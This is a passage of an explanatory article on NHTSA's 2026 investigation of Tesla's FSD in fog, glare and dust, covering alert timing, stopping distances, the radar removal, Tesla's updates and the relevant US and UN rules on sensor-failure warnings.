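provided that T is longer than the reaction time. The table uses the same speed and braking, with a stationary obstacle. The slower driver might be one who has been looking away.

| Warning before impact | Distance left | Reaction time 1.5 s | Reaction time 2.5 s |
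|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | hits at 108 km/h | hits at 108 km/h |
| 2 s | 60 m | hits at 95 km/h | hits at 108 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | hits at 59 km/h | hits at 95 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | stops 11 m short | hits at 59 km/h |
| 5 s | 150 m | stops 41 m short | stops 11 m short |

On a wet road with braking at 5 m/s², the attentive driver needs 135 m to stop. US road designers more cautiously assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s², which gives 207 m, or almost seven seconds of travel at this speed.

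A moving obstacle is easier to avoid. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, the driver only has to slow by 10 m/s and can manage with a gap of about 22 m. At the closing speed of 10 m/s, that gap still takes more than two seconds to close.

All of this counts back from the impact, but a monitor cannot predict when that will happen. If dust hides a stopped lorry from the cameras, the software cannot calculate the distance to it, so the monitor has to react to the loss of visibility itself. A sensible rule would be to warn as soon as the distance at which the cameras can reliably detect an obstacle drops below the stopping distance. The stopping distance is 109 m at 30 m/s and 39 m at 15 m/s, so fog that calls for a warning on a motorway may need none in town.

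Suppose a car enters a dust cloud at 30 m/s and a lorry is standing 120 m inside it, four seconds away. If the monitor takes two seconds to recognise the dust and another second to show an alert, the driver has one second left. If both steps together take 0.3 seconds, the driver has 3.7 seconds and stops about 2 m short of the lorry. The monitor detects the dust in both cases, so a test that records only detection would give the same result for both.

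A warning is also not enough if the driver can't see either. In glare, a person can lower the sun visor, squint or look at the lane markings, and may well see more than the cameras. In thick fog, neither the driver nor the cameras can see much, so the car should slow down while it alerts the driver.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One of them breaks the delay into steps. For each kind of poor visibility, Tesla has to give the time

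- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to keep driving or hand over
- from detection to the first alert
- from the alert until FSD switches itself off

Tesla also has to describe any braking or steering at or before the handover, and name the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. For each crash, it has to give the time between the last poor-visibility alert and the impact. A crash counts if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, so Tesla has to include crashes where the system switched itself off just before the collision. In 2024 the limit was 30 seconds.

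NHTSA distinguishes alerts that the driver can see, alerts that the driver can see and hear, and alerts that never reach the driver. The last group matters because an engineer reading the logs afterwards may find that the system detected the fault, even though the driver received no warning.

Other requests concern the alert itself. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what tests Tesla ran on whether drivers would still recognise the need to take over. Drivers usually read red as more urgent than yellow, and they can hear a chime without looking at the screen, so the change may have slowed their responses. Tesla's reasons are not public, but if the alert often went off without need, drivers might have learned to ignore it, and a milder version might have worked better.

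NHTSA has also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and the braking they cause, and whether this made the system miss more real cases. For an older monitor called Legacy Vision Failsafe and another called Vision Failsafe Ranker, it wants the number of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses. These four numbers would give the detection coverage and the false alarm rate, which cannot be worked out from the crash reports. Both measures would still depend on how Tesla labelled its test pictures and on how many of them show fog, glare or dust, which NHTSA has also asked for.

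In one request, NHTSA lists fifteen statements from advertising and social media posts. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive Elon Musk wrote that FSD can operate in all conditions. NHTSA asks whether such statements are accurate and whether they imply more ability than the system has. A driver who believes them has less reason to keep watching the road in fog, and so may react more slowly. The agency suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they had to step in.

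### Radar and the case for cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to have a forward radar. In mid-2021 the company began to move to cameras alone, and introduced the degradation detection system through a software update. Radar would have helped in fog and dust because its waves, about 4 mm long, pass through droplets and grains that scatter visible light.

Musk argued that radar made the whole system worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he told the site's editor that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". His argument had some basis, because the car radars of the time measured distance and speed well but were poor at locating an object in height, so a bridge over the road could look like a stopped lorry in the lane. Software that trusted the radar might brake for bridges, and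 teaching it to ignore stationary echoes would make it ignore a stopped lorry too.

Musk conceded in the same messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. The editor replied that it did, and Musk did not answer that point. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of the change. The site is strongly critical of Tesla on this subject, but the messages give Musk's position in his own words.

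His argument is strongest in clear weather, when the cameras have a good signal that the radar could spoil. The investigation is about conditions in which the cameras see poorly. A poor radar echo may add little to a sharp picture but a lot to a washed-out one, and software can weight its sensors accordingly. Tesla's test records might show whether it could have done this well with the radar it had in 2021.

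NHTSA has asked for some of those records. Its July letter demands the emails, test results and safety assessments connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had given the agency earlier. The agency says the document appears relevant to changes in the monitor and to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar catches things cameras miss, but that is a guess from the title, as the document is not public.

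### Tesla's updates

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. The dates suggest a connection but don't prove one. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The effect could have been just an earlier alert, which would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

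In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its concern also covers the updated version.

Tesla has also announced a more direct remedy. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the agency's preliminary evaluation, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the loss of vision in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw readings instead of the finished picture from the image signal processor.

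A calculation with the noise formula for weak light shows how this could help in glare. Suppose light from a dark car releases 1,000 electrons in each sensor cell, and light from the road around it releases 1,100. The difference of 100 is three times the noise of about 32. If scattered sunlight adds 20,000 electrons everywhere, the difference is still 100, but the noise rises to about 145, so the car is no longer visible in a single cell. Averaging over 100 cells lowers the noise to about 15 and makes the car visible again. A finished picture with 256 levels could lose the difference permanently, because one level may cover 100 electrons or more at this brightness.

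Even in raw readings, a completely full cell gives the same maximum value however much more light reaches it, and no processing can recover light that dust has blocked before it reaches the lens. "Eliminates" is therefore a strong claim even for glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind it and wants to know, for each crash, whether photon-counting would have improved detection.

### Where the case stands

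The public knows little about Tesla's side beyond what the agency has summarised. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publishing the answers it had marked confidential would help competitors and let hostile parties smear the brand. A later reply is confidential in full, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

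Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA extended their deadline to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include requests about the radar records, photon-counting, the details of each crash and the efforts to reduce false alarms. Answers about delays, the change to the alert and the four counts for each monitor were still due on 12 August.

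The memo appears to be the latest public document in the case. No recall or closing decision had followed by early December 2026, so it was still unclear whether the late alerts amount to a defect, whether the update fixed them, and what Tesla knew when it removed the radar.

### What the rules require when a sensor fails

No US standard sets a minimum warning time for a system like FSD. The closest rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 on automatic emergency braking, which brakes for a vehicle or pedestrian ahead if the driver doesn't. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and amended it that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The braking system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including those caused only by a blocked sensor, and light a warning symbol if it finds one.

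In a car that relies on cameras, mud on the front camera would have to trigger this symbol. It is less clear whether low sun would, because it does not block or break anything. The standard's braking tests avoid driving straight towards or away from a low sun, so passing them does not show how a car copes with the glare that NHTSA is investigating.

The automatic emergency braking rule has lacked an agreed way to check the malfunction warning. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed procedures for verifying that a braking system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, but its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, does not describe them. A simple test would be to cover the camera, drive off and time how long the warning symbol takes to appear.

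The same proposal would delay compliance for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA argues that current systems struggle at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the pressure group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that even before the proposal, lawsuits and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the proposal.

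Europe, Japan and many other countries use regulations agreed at the United Nations, which the United States does not apply. UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans. It requires a steady yellow warning light for any failure that stops the system from meeting the rules, including sensor blindness or misalignment that the system has detected. Testers check the light by cutting the power to a component or unplugging a connection between two components. The light must come on within ten seconds once the car is under way, and come on again after the ignition is switched off and back on.

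An unplugged sensor is about the easiest fault to detect, since the signal disappears. The test doesn't show how quickly a car detects a film of dirt or sun glare on the lens. Ten seconds is also a long time at high speed. That delay is acceptable here because the driver is in control and the braking system is only a backup in case the driver makes a mistake.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and distance by themselves while the driver may look away from the road. Because the driver cannot be relied on to notice a problem first, the regulation sets how much warning the car must give. The car has to ask the driver to take over with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and make the request more urgent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it normally has to keep driving safely for at least ten seconds after the request before it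 begins to do so. At 30 m/s, it covers 300 m in that time, nearly three times the distance an attentive driver needs to stop.

This only works if the car's sensors still function, or if it at least has enough information to continue for a while. The manufacturer must therefore design the car to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate, for instance by slowing down, handing over control early or preventing the system from switching on. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. The approval authority checks the car's reaction to faults through fault injection, feeding in signals that imitate a failed unit.

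| Rule | How the test causes the fault | Required warning | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Procedure proposed in November 2026 | Warning symbol | Compliance from September 2029; proposal to move this to 2031 |
| UN Regulation 152 | Tester cuts power or unplugs a connection | Yellow light within ten seconds | In force since 2020; EU law has required emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024 |
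| UN Regulation 157 | Authority feeds in signals of a failed unit | Request to take over, normally at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop | In force since 2021; up to 130 km/h since 2023 |

FSD falls between the last two rows. Like an emergency brake, it leaves the driver responsible at all times, so Tesla can argue that a late alert leaves a driver who is watching the road no worse off. But FSD steers and brakes for long stretches, as a car under Regulation 157 does, and a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour will probably need more than 1.5 seconds. A newer UN rule, Regulation 171, covers supervised driver assistance. In the US, NHTSA has to judge case by case whether an alert gives "sufficient time to respond", and it doesn't specify a number of seconds in its letters.
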